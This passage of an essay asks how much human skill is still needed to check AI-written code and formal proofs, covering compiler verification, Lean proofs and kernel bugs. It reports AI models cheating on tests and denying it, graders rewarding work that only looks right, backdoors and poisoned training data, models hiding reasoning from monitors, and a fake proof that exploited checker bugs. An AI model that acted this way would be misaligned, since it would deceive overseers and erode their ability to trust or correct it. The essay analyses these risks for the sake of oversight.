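Regulators approve most aircraft software without a proof of this kind, using a standard called DO-178C. Its Level A applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. Developers have to show that their tests exercise the whole structure of the program, and they may measure this coverage on the source code. However, compilers sometimes add machine code that matches no source statement, such as a call to a routine for copying memory, and at Level A developers have to verify that this code is correct. Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* quotes a companion document, DO-248C, under which developers who measure coverage on the source must establish whether the machine code is directly traceable to it.

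LDRA's *Object Code Verification Technical Briefing* points out that the standard doesn't require anyone to automate this work. (Both companies sell tools for it.) Somebody therefore has to be able to match instructions to source statements, recognise an extra branch or call, explain why the compiler added it, and show that it is correct. This takes knowledge of the source language, the processor and the compiler's usual behaviour.

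However, this check covers only code that the compiler has added, so it might not reveal a step that the compiler had removed, such as Microsoft's password erasure. Traceable code can also be wrong. In the function that compared 1 with 255, every instruction could have corresponded to a source statement, and the answer would still have been wrong. Developers need other tests to catch such errors.

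Engineers have several ways to reduce the reading. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska describe a tracing tool they developed for an Airbus control system. Certification authorities accepted its workflow for the highest level. Leroy mentions companies that turned off all optimisations and reviewed the assembly by hand, which was expensive and made the programs slower. According to Berger and colleagues, safety-critical projects usually keep one version of a compiler for a product's whole life, because its faults and their workarounds are well understood. Much of that knowledge applies only to that version.

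### A proved program with two bugs

In early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. One of the main theorems covers any data d smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level l:

decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

People can understand this theorem without knowing anything about compression, but they could easily overestimate what it proves. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip did not compress, including damaged or malicious ones. Lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format, so the verification as a whole isn't empty, but somebody has to read the theorems together and work out what is missing.

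The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip that spring. The blogger asked a Claude agent to look for faults, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent set up 16 programs to feed lean-zip unusual inputs, and they completed more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours. It found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive given how often such faults have affected C compression libraries.

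It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which used the size stated in a file without checking it. A tiny file with an enormous stated size could crash the program by making it request more memory than the machine had. No theorem covered this part. Anyone who compared the list of theorems with the list of source files could have noticed the gap, even if they couldn't write a proof.

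The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, which handles memory for programs written in Lean. When a program asked for a very large block of memory, a calculation could wrap round to a small number, so the runtime reserved far too little space and then wrote past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean then released. Lean-zip's proofs assumed the runtime was correct, so more work on its theorems would not have revealed the bug. Finding it took the kind of testing people use on ordinary C and C++ code, though here an AI did most of the work.

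### Are the remaining skills rarer?

In all of these cases, people no longer had to read most of the output, but they still had to judge several other things:

| What people still rely on | A fault there | Knowledge that would help someone notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | Lean-zip had no theorem about opening archives | What the program has to do, and what untrusted files can contain |
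| The formal description of a language | LLVM's developers used conflicting meanings | How each optimisation uses the rules |
| The formal description of hardware | CompCert's PowerPC description lacked a size limit | The processor's instruction format |
| Software outside the proof | Lean's runtime reserved too little memory | How C++ programs handle memory |
| The proof kernel | Rocq has had about one critical bug a year | The logic that the kernel implements |

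The knowledge in the middle rows includes much of what assembly programmers knew. Berger and colleagues had to understand ARM instructions at least as well as someone who reads them for a living, and also describe them formally. Probably fewer people can do both than can read assembly, although nobody seems to have counted either group.

But the world needs fewer of them. One good description of ARM can support checks on billions of devices, and one kernel can check everybody's proofs. Researchers can also shrink this part of the trusted computing base. *Granite* (2026) presents a proof that reaches down to a processor's circuits. People still have to trust about 700 lines describing what the instructions do and may leak, along with a model of the memory, the Rocq kernel and a few other parts. However, a mistake in one of these shared descriptions can affect every proof that depends on it.

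Specifications are different because each new program needs its own. De Moura expects AI to write the proofs and code and even to draft specifications, but argues that reading a specification and confirming that it is what people meant "remains the human job". He thinks formal mathematics is easier to read than to write. He is not a neutral judge of Lean, but the lean-zip theorem is much easier to follow than the code, which supports his view.

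This skill needn't be rare if the notation suits the people who use it. Framatome's control engineers can check a diagram of a reactor's safety logic without knowing C or Rocq, and they probably understand the reactor better than any compiler expert. It is harder to notice what a specification leaves out. De Moura mentions that a newer tool, built on Lean, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of a method for keeping computers in agreement. Two separate tools had missed it. If specialists can overlook such errors in work they set out to verify, we shouldn't assume that ordinary programmers will spot them in specifications drafted by AI.

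## How far does the comparison between compilers and AI models hold?

A compiler starts from a program in a language with published rules, while a language model that writes code usually starts from a request in ordinary English. Some programmers see working from such requests as one more abstraction layer. Haldar argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that compilers let people write in high-level languages instead of assembly, and that language models now let them state what they want.

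If that is right, the history of the older layers is encouraging. Das (2025), a programmer who has spent over a decade writing a compiler for fun, found that complaints about AI-written code match those about early compilers almost point by point. People said both produced bad code, took away control, and left programmers unable to repair software they no longer understood. Compilers got better, and many people who only wanted to solve a problem, such as scientists building a model, gladly accepted the loss of control. Few programmers now read assembly, and ordinary software has rarely suffered for it.

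AI-written code has also spread about as quickly as compiled code did. IBM estimated that Fortran produced over half of the instructions for the 704 within about eighteen months of its release. When Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). The company's stock-market filing gives a figure of over 90% of code contributions for September, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

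The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing. According to the filing, the average amount of code per engineer per day is also more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. To review all of this code, they would need to read more than 45 times as much as an engineer who read only their own work in 2024.

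### Same request, different code

Critics often object that language models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic, so the same input can give different outputs. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of asking a model to add error handling to a function. The model might add validation checks one time and error codes the next.

Haldar calls this objection "not even wrong", because computing is already full of unpredictable parts, such as garbage collectors and virtual machines. Engineers build reliable systems from such parts anyway.

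Determinism seems mostly irrelevant to the comparison. The Ubuntu compiler that treated 1 as greater than 255 was consistently wrong. A virtual machine can produce different machine code on every run and still be right each time. The definition of a correct translation allows this variation, and Das also accepts it as long as the compiler preserves the program's meaning. Engineers who made a model give identical output for the same prompt would still not know whether its code was right. Once a model has written a program, that program is an ordinary file that people can test as often as they like.

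A few checks need determinism, including reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling. People can still use both on AI-written code, but these checks only test whether the binary matches the source code, so neither can show that the code matches the prompt.

Haldar's argument about unreliable parts has a more serious gap. TCP can resend lost data because it numbers the pieces, so the receiver can tell when one is missing. For AI-written code, Haldar suggests clear specifications, tests and human feedback, and points out that programmers can quickly run the code and compare the result with what they intended. This is good advice, but it works only if someone knows what they intended in enough detail to recognise a failure.

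### What should the translation preserve?

Trail of Bits has a stronger argument about what each tool is supposed to do. A compiler must preserve a program's meaning, and everyone agrees that it has a bug if it doesn't. A request to "fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify which login system is at fault, what counts as fixed, or which attacks the new code must resist. The C standard defines which results a program may produce, but no such standard exists for English requests, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the code is correct without either having misread anything.

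To show that even a precise request can leave something open, Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function into Python. The function is almost the same as `adder2`:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three models produced a Python function that returns `n + 1`. Trail of Bits objects that this changes the meaning when `n` is the largest number a C `int` can hold, usually 2,147,483,647. The result is undefined in C, but Python returns 2,147,483,648.

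However, the models made no mistake by the definition used for compilers. If C permits any result for that input, it permits 2,147,483,648. But the C programmer may have wanted something that the code doesn't express. Perhaps their compiler wrapped the result round to a negative number and another part of the program relied on this, in which case an optimising compiler could break the program too.

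Suppose someone gives the same function to a rule-based translator that, according to its manual, imitates 32-bit wraparound arithmetic. The table compares what a person could check in each case.

| Question | Rule-based translator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Python match the C wherever C defines the answer? | Yes, and a proof can settle it | Yes, and the same proof can settle it |
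| Is the result for 2,147,483,647 the promised one? | Yes, a test gives −2,147,483,648, as the manual says | A test gives 2,147,483,648, but nobody promised anything |
| Does the rest of the program need that result? | Someone has to read the rest of the program | Someone has to read the rest of the program |
| Will the tool treat the next function in the same way? | Yes, if it follows its rules, which people can test or prove once | Someone has to check the next function |

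If we replace the C function with the sentence "Give each new customer the next ticket number," the rule-based translator rejects it because it isn't C. A language model might well produce the same line, `n + 1`, but there is no longer any C code to compare it with. A test can confirm that 7 becomes 8. The request leaves open whether the numbers should restart each morning, and whether two desks will issue tickets at once, in which case two customers could get the same number. Testers can easily check either point, but only after somebody has thought of it.

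The last row of the table has the most effect on how many experts people need. When LLVM's developers correct a faulty optimisation, they correct it for everyone who updates. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, argues that people can rely on the major compilers despite their bugs because developers can trace a reported fault to particular lines, repair it, and add a test that stops it coming back. Developers can't do this with a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can retrain a model to make a fault less common, but that gives weaker assurance. They can also add tests to each program the model writes, but those tests protect only that program. So a small group of specialists can't check AI-written code for everyone the way compiler teams check compilers.

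In this respect a model is more like a programmer than a compiler. People have always given programmers vague requests and relied on reviews and tests to find misunderstandings. Trail of Bits recommends treating a model's code like that of a junior developer who has never seen the project. Current models are far more capable than that description suggests, but even an excellent programmer can misread a project on the first day. Herb Sutter, a leading C++ expert, has a stricter rule. In *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*, he refuses to commit AI-written code to a product unless he or an expert he trusts has reviewed it in detail and fully understands it. This rule would be very hard to follow with 45 times as much code.

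### Keeping the code and losing the request

Programmers keep source code and can throw away the binary, because they can always compile it again. When they use AI, they usually keep the generated code, edit it later, and discard the prompts. Das compares this to storing a compiler's binary and then editing and debugging the machine code.

This partly helps checking, since the code people keep is in a language programmers can read. But the prompt may have been the only record of what the code was for. In Microsoft's password program, only the source showed that the programmer had meant to erase the memory. If a team discards the prompt, later reviewers can see what the code does but may not be able to tell that it omits something the team asked for.

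Trail of Bits describes how missing context can mislead both a model and a reviewer. A developer asked Claude for help when Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, crashed. Claude blamed a function that calls itself and submitted a long rewrite. The crash disappeared. Vendetect's creator, who had written the function months earlier, found Claude's explanation plausible, but then noticed that the tool's output was empty and its tests were failing.

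The function was fine. The kind of data it received meant it could call itself only a few times, though this was not obvious from the code. The crash happened because the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac normally treats as the same name. This is one case with an older model, and a human stranger might have made the same mistake. Still, the person who asked for help could see only that the crash had stopped. The reviewer rejected the fix by using the tests and knowledge of what the function was for.

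Teams could instead keep their prompts and regenerate the whole program whenever they wanted a change. Das thinks this may happen one day. But until models reliably preserve what the prompt specifies, each new version could differ in ways nobody asked for, and the team would have to repeat every check that depended on the old version's details.

### Errors that a grader has approved

Most miscompilations come from a developer's mistake. They may be hard to notice, but nothing about how people build compilers favours mistakes that look right, whereas training an AI model can favour them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, another model or a set of tests) scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If a program that only seems to work gets full marks, training reinforces it as strongly as a correct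 one.

Compilers resemble AI models in one way, because their surviving bugs are also the ones that tests missed. This is partly why Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in LLVM. But compiler testers use test results to remove faults, whereas training also uses them to make the model produce more of whatever passed, which can include outputs that exploit flaws in the grader.

AI models sometimes cheat to pass tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI detected the cheating with an automated monitor and compared its results with cases that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may miss some attempts, AISI treats its counts as minimums. In one test, a set-up error made the task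 impossible, and the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

These results don't show that the graders used in training caused the cheating, or how often models cheat in everyday programming. But they make a passed test weaker evidence of correctness, especially if the model could see the test or interfere with it. They also limit what we can infer from Marcozzi and colleagues' finding that compiler bugs rarely harm ordinary software, because that finding was about accidental bugs. Errors that training has favoured may be concentrated in places the usual checks don't cover, even though nobody planted them. To find them, reviewers need to understand the task well enough to look for things the grader didn't measure.

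### Is training a model like rebuilding a compiler?

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, argue that each phase of training compounds earlier compromises. They say this is Thompson's attack, the self-copying compiler backdoor, "all over again". Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* also refers to Thompson and asks how anyone would recognise behaviour a model had inherited from something earlier in its lineage.

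Developers do use old models to build new ones. According to Montoro, Anthropic's filing describes each version of Claude as helping to build the next by working on experiments, training data, code, automated evaluations and safety audits. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported. The parts of the analogy line up roughly like this:

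| | Thompson's compiler | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The compiler's source code | Training data, training code and graders |
| Binary | The compiled compiler | The model's weights |
| Rebuild | Compiling the source with the old binary | Training a new model with the old one's help |
| What may pass to the next version | An exact copy of the backdoor | A tendency, perhaps altered or lost on the way |

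The analogy first weakens at the source, which was clean in Thompson's attack. In Raghavan and Schneier's main example, an attacker plants coded instructions on web pages and waits for developers to collect them as training data. This corrupts the source itself, which is more like the xz backdoor. People could in principle find the instructions by reading the data, but there is far too much to read.

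Raghavan and Schneier also state that "fine-tuning preserves backdoors", without citing an experiment. Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training, which is closer to patching a binary than to rebuilding it, and it would not be surprising if a backdoor survived a patch aimed at something else. Their claim does not cover whether a backdoor would survive when developers train a new model from scratch using text or code from the old one.

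Diverse double-compiling has no direct equivalent for models, because it relies on uncompromised compilers leading to identical files. Two uncompromised models asked to write training data would write different text, and developers who trained on it would get different weights. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

The analogy works better for inspection, since Thompson reportedly also altered the disassembler that could have exposed the backdoor. Raghavan and Schneier worry that AI systems can't verify their own integrity, because the same corrupted mechanisms would do the verifying. If Claude helps audit its successor, a flaw they share could escape the audit. A model from another company might catch it, much as a second compiler can expose a backdoor in the first. But models trained on many of the same web pages are probably less independent than GCC and Intel's compiler,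 and people would have to compare the models' judgements instead of checking that two files match.

### Less working to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something a little like a compiler's listing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

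That warning now looks justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which AISI published in December 2026, found that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

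Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over very long stretches of text. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing down the steps, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

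A model's written reasoning was never as dependable as a compiler's listing, which, when accurate, shows the instructions the processor will run. The model's written steps need not match the calculation that produced its answer. But a reviewer could still use them to guess why the model had written a function in a particular way, which is useful when nobody has kept the prompt. Without them, the reviewer has to work out the reasons from the code, the tests and what the team remembers wanting.

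## When an AI supplies a formal proof, what must a human still be able to check?

If people can check any kind of AI work without much skill, it should be formal proofs. A proof kernel checks every step, so the person receiving the proof doesn't need to know why the AI chose it, whereas a reviewer of AI-written code often has to guess why a model wrote a function in a particular way. Mathematics also has unusually good specifications, since mathematicians agree on what a statement like Fermat's Last Theorem says.

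There is now a lot of formal proof to check. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of 13 million lines that its AI had written in 11 days. The following month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with code for the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

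The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before treating it as evidence for a theorem. Does the statement in Lean match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Which axioms does it use? Does a second kernel accept it? Kevin Buzzard, who runs the project to encourage mathematicians to learn Lean, expects most of OpenAI's results to pass, but points out that for many of them nobody has asked all four yet.

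### Zero is a natural number

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, it amounts to this:

```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0.

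Lean will compile a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a statement can be properly written and still be false. It would reject any proof of that version but accept a one-line proof of the opposite, and a careless reader might conclude that a computer had disproved the actual theorem. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof compiles and nothing looks wrong.

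| Conditions in the statement | Is it true? | What Lean would accept |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z can be 0; n is at least 3 | No | A proof that the statement is false |
| x, y, z are at least 1; n is exactly 3 | Yes | A proof of one case, which mathematicians settled in the eighteenth century |
| x, y, z are at least 1; n is at least 3 | Yes | A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the problem with zero. Often the mismatch is obvious. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results, roughly one in eight, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, so a reader can't assume that a paper with Lean code has a formal proof of its main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did this for every paper, and Buzzard suspects the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity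 conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4.

Other statements are hard even for experts to read because they depend on long definitions. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a library that according to Hales has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, so people can use its definitions without rereading them. But Mathlib lacks some definitions, and one project had to write more than 10,000 lines of code on top of it to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry.

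Buzzard's most striking case is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem lists all of these groups, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean, about 5,600 of which are definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

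That is better evidence than it may sound, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. But it doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. If a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would accept a weaker result than the famous one.

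AI can help people read formal statements. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes Theo, a system in which agents translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. Theo formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, but its developers still had human experts judge whether the results were faithful to the papers' arguments.

### Ninety-six cores and a list of axioms

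Some formal proofs are too large to compile on an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, he put it in a sandbox, which stops a program from harming the rest of the computer, because Lean files can run arbitrary code. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Few mathematicians own a machine like that, so for the largest proofs they have to borrow one or trust someone who has one.

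Checking the axioms takes a little more knowledge. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses a few standard ones, but an author can add more, and a theorem is easy to prove if an equivalent statement has been added as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, but the reader has to know which ones belong there. Extra axioms can be legitimate. *Beyond the Library* allows clearly labelled results from earlier papers, much as mathematicians cite each other's work, but somebody then has to check those statements too.

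A tool called Comparator automates much of this checking. According to Lean's package site, the user supplies a challenge file, a solution file and a list of permitted axioms, and can add a second kernel. If the challenge file states the right theorem, the user doesn't have to read the solution, however long.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four of Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted every file. The newest version of Lean failed to compile two of the files, and it listed an additional standard axiom for eight theorems, although their meaning had not changed. The worst result was on the first question, where thirteen statements on the website went beyond what the files proved. This was a small audit of one site by its own publisher, but the errors were in the sentences people would read, which kernels do not check.

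### A false answer to the Collatz conjecture

AI has made bugs in kernels easier to find. Rocq's kernel had averaged about one critical bug a year, but in early 2026 people working with Claude found seven bugs in it.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, who had co-written a proof assistant with a verified kernel, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

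The disproof was fake. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of definition, while nanoda made that check but skipped a different one. Kumar's proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never examined and that nanoda examined but wrongly accepted.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version came out the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and its developer had fixed it about a week earlier, but Kumar had used a slightly older copy of nanoda. He believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

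De Moura takes this as evidence that independent checking still works, because the false proof passed only because each program had a separate bug. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean (2026) therefore advised people who might receive malicious proofs to update both checkers.

I would put less weight on the number of bugs than he does.

Testing with Csmith showed that two unrelated compilers rarely make the same mistake by accident. But an author who can search two proof checkers for bugs can get an invalid proof past both by exploiting a different bug in each.

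Checkers can also be less independent than they look. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compares storing huge proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Two days later, de Moura had something close to a counterexample. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI that specialises in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately looking for mistakes, though, so Paulson could still be right about proofs that people submitted in earnest.

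Paulson mainly recommends putting less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has complicated kinds of definition built in, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. Isabelle's developers instead construct such definitions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but a mistake there can't make the kernel accept a contradiction.

Even a perfect kernel helps only if people see its actual result. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in how Lean handled text that made it display a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem marked as checked. An engineer at Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

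### Checkers that come with proofs

Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, used his leave that summer to try to build a checker that could justify each of its own steps in set theory (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). He gave up after a few weeks because it was too slow, but the attempt led to a better design.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the Lean checker con-leche and a proof about what it accepts, both under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's method can't accept a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

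Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the lean-zip test had already found a serious bug in the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Running both is a little like diverse double-compiling, since one design goes through two independent sets of tools. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both sets contain the same bug. After the Collatz case, people should also ask whether an attacker could combine two different bugs. The official kernel also checked con-leche's proof, so the new checker is not fully independent of that kernel.

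In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People checked it with tools including con-leche, which was available partly because a specialist happened to have a free summer.

Lean's Kernel Arena tests 36 proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In a round in late 2026, nine of them accepted at least one invalid proof, while the official kernel and a checker called nanoda were among those that accepted none. These results give people a sensible way to choose a checker without reading its code, but the arena can include only the kinds of invalid proof that somebody has thought of. Size is another problem. According to de Moura, one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, people are proposing libraries of over a billion, and the current way of running external checkers won't work at that scale.

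A kernel could also follow its rules correctly while the rules were inconsistent. Very few people can judge whether they are, but those people have already done much of the work. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates between set theory and a relative of Lean's logic. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer match for statements in second-order arithmetic, a language that covers whole numbers and sets of them. Lean's logic proves such a statement exactly when standard set theory does with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. This result concerns Lean's theory, so it would not have prevented the Collatz bug, which was a programming mistake.

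### The proof people read

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but deny that it shows the paper's argument is correct.

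They illustrate the problem with p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This equation fails at x = 0, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the code compiled could have believed that their own incorrect proof was sound.

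Whenever an AI revises a proof until Lean accepts it, the final version is likely to differ from the original argument. Lean checks whether the final version proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different proof to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size of G and its derivatives up to order r. The paper and the Lean code then give different bounds on the solution:

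- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. The extra derivative comes from the infinite series it sums, which differs from the one in the other proof. An estimate about pressure also differs in both its formula and its method. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help find these differences, but describe checking them by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

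None of this casts doubt on the main theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own lemmas. But it matters to a mathematician who wants to cite the four-derivative bound for something else. Lean hasn't checked that bound, so somebody has to check the paper's proof by reading it. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the bound is wrong.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it is little evidence of how often a translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) offers a more practical answer, at least for Euclidean geometry. Its system, PISTIS, splits the written proof into pieces and translates them separately, so that each step in Lean corresponds to a step in the original.

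Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same differences. He read OpenAI's paper twice and found it convincing but incomplete in places. He argues that people should instead validate all 423,500 lines of the Lean code, because a conceptual error in any line would invalidate the proof. That is far more than people need to check. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows even if an intermediate lemma is odd. People only need to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on.

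Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability, and by that standard a sound Lean proof of the right statement is enough. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), however, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and tried to resist it. Studying proofs this way builds the intuition that mathematicians use to notice when a definition looks wrong, so even people who care only about reliability have some reason to want others to keep reading proofs.

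### A bet of $256

Two specialists in formal methods have publicly bet on how quickly experts can find flaws in AI-written proofs. One expects that within a year somebody will post an AI-written Lean proof of an important result, that the proof will pass Comparator despite a flaw, and that nobody will find the flaw for at least 48 hours even though two or more experienced Lean programmers examine it. A bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would count as a flaw.

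He argues that AI companies have an incentive to train models on Lean proofs, because a machine can grade them, and that models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. He concedes that everyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat, but he expects later cheats to be much harder to spot.

His opponent, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean itself, also expects models to cheat and people to find more bugs. But he is betting on the reviewers, because Lean lets them inspect a proof in many different forms, and a trick that works in one form often fails in another. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's workings also has to use distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for.

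The evidence on bugs seems to favour the second bettor so far. Gopinathan took three days to isolate the Collatz bug, but the proof's reviewers had not been fooled, and as of December Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The second bettor is more likely to lose because of a wrong statement, which he admits he has analysed less. His reviewers are experts on Lean, but they would also need someone who knows a particular sporadic group well to notice if one of the 5,600 lines behind the classification theorem defined that group too loosely.

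## What do scalable oversight methods ask of the human judge?

A proof kernel can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but nothing comparable exists for most AI work, such as a research plan or a change to a large program. Somebody has to judge it, and that person may know much less about the subject than the AI does. Researchers have proposed several ways to help, and the main ones leave different jobs to the person:

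| Method | What the AI does | What the person does | Skill the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers | Picks the winner | Following an argument down to one disputed step |
| Critique | A model points out possible faults | Decides which objections are right | Recognising a valid objection |
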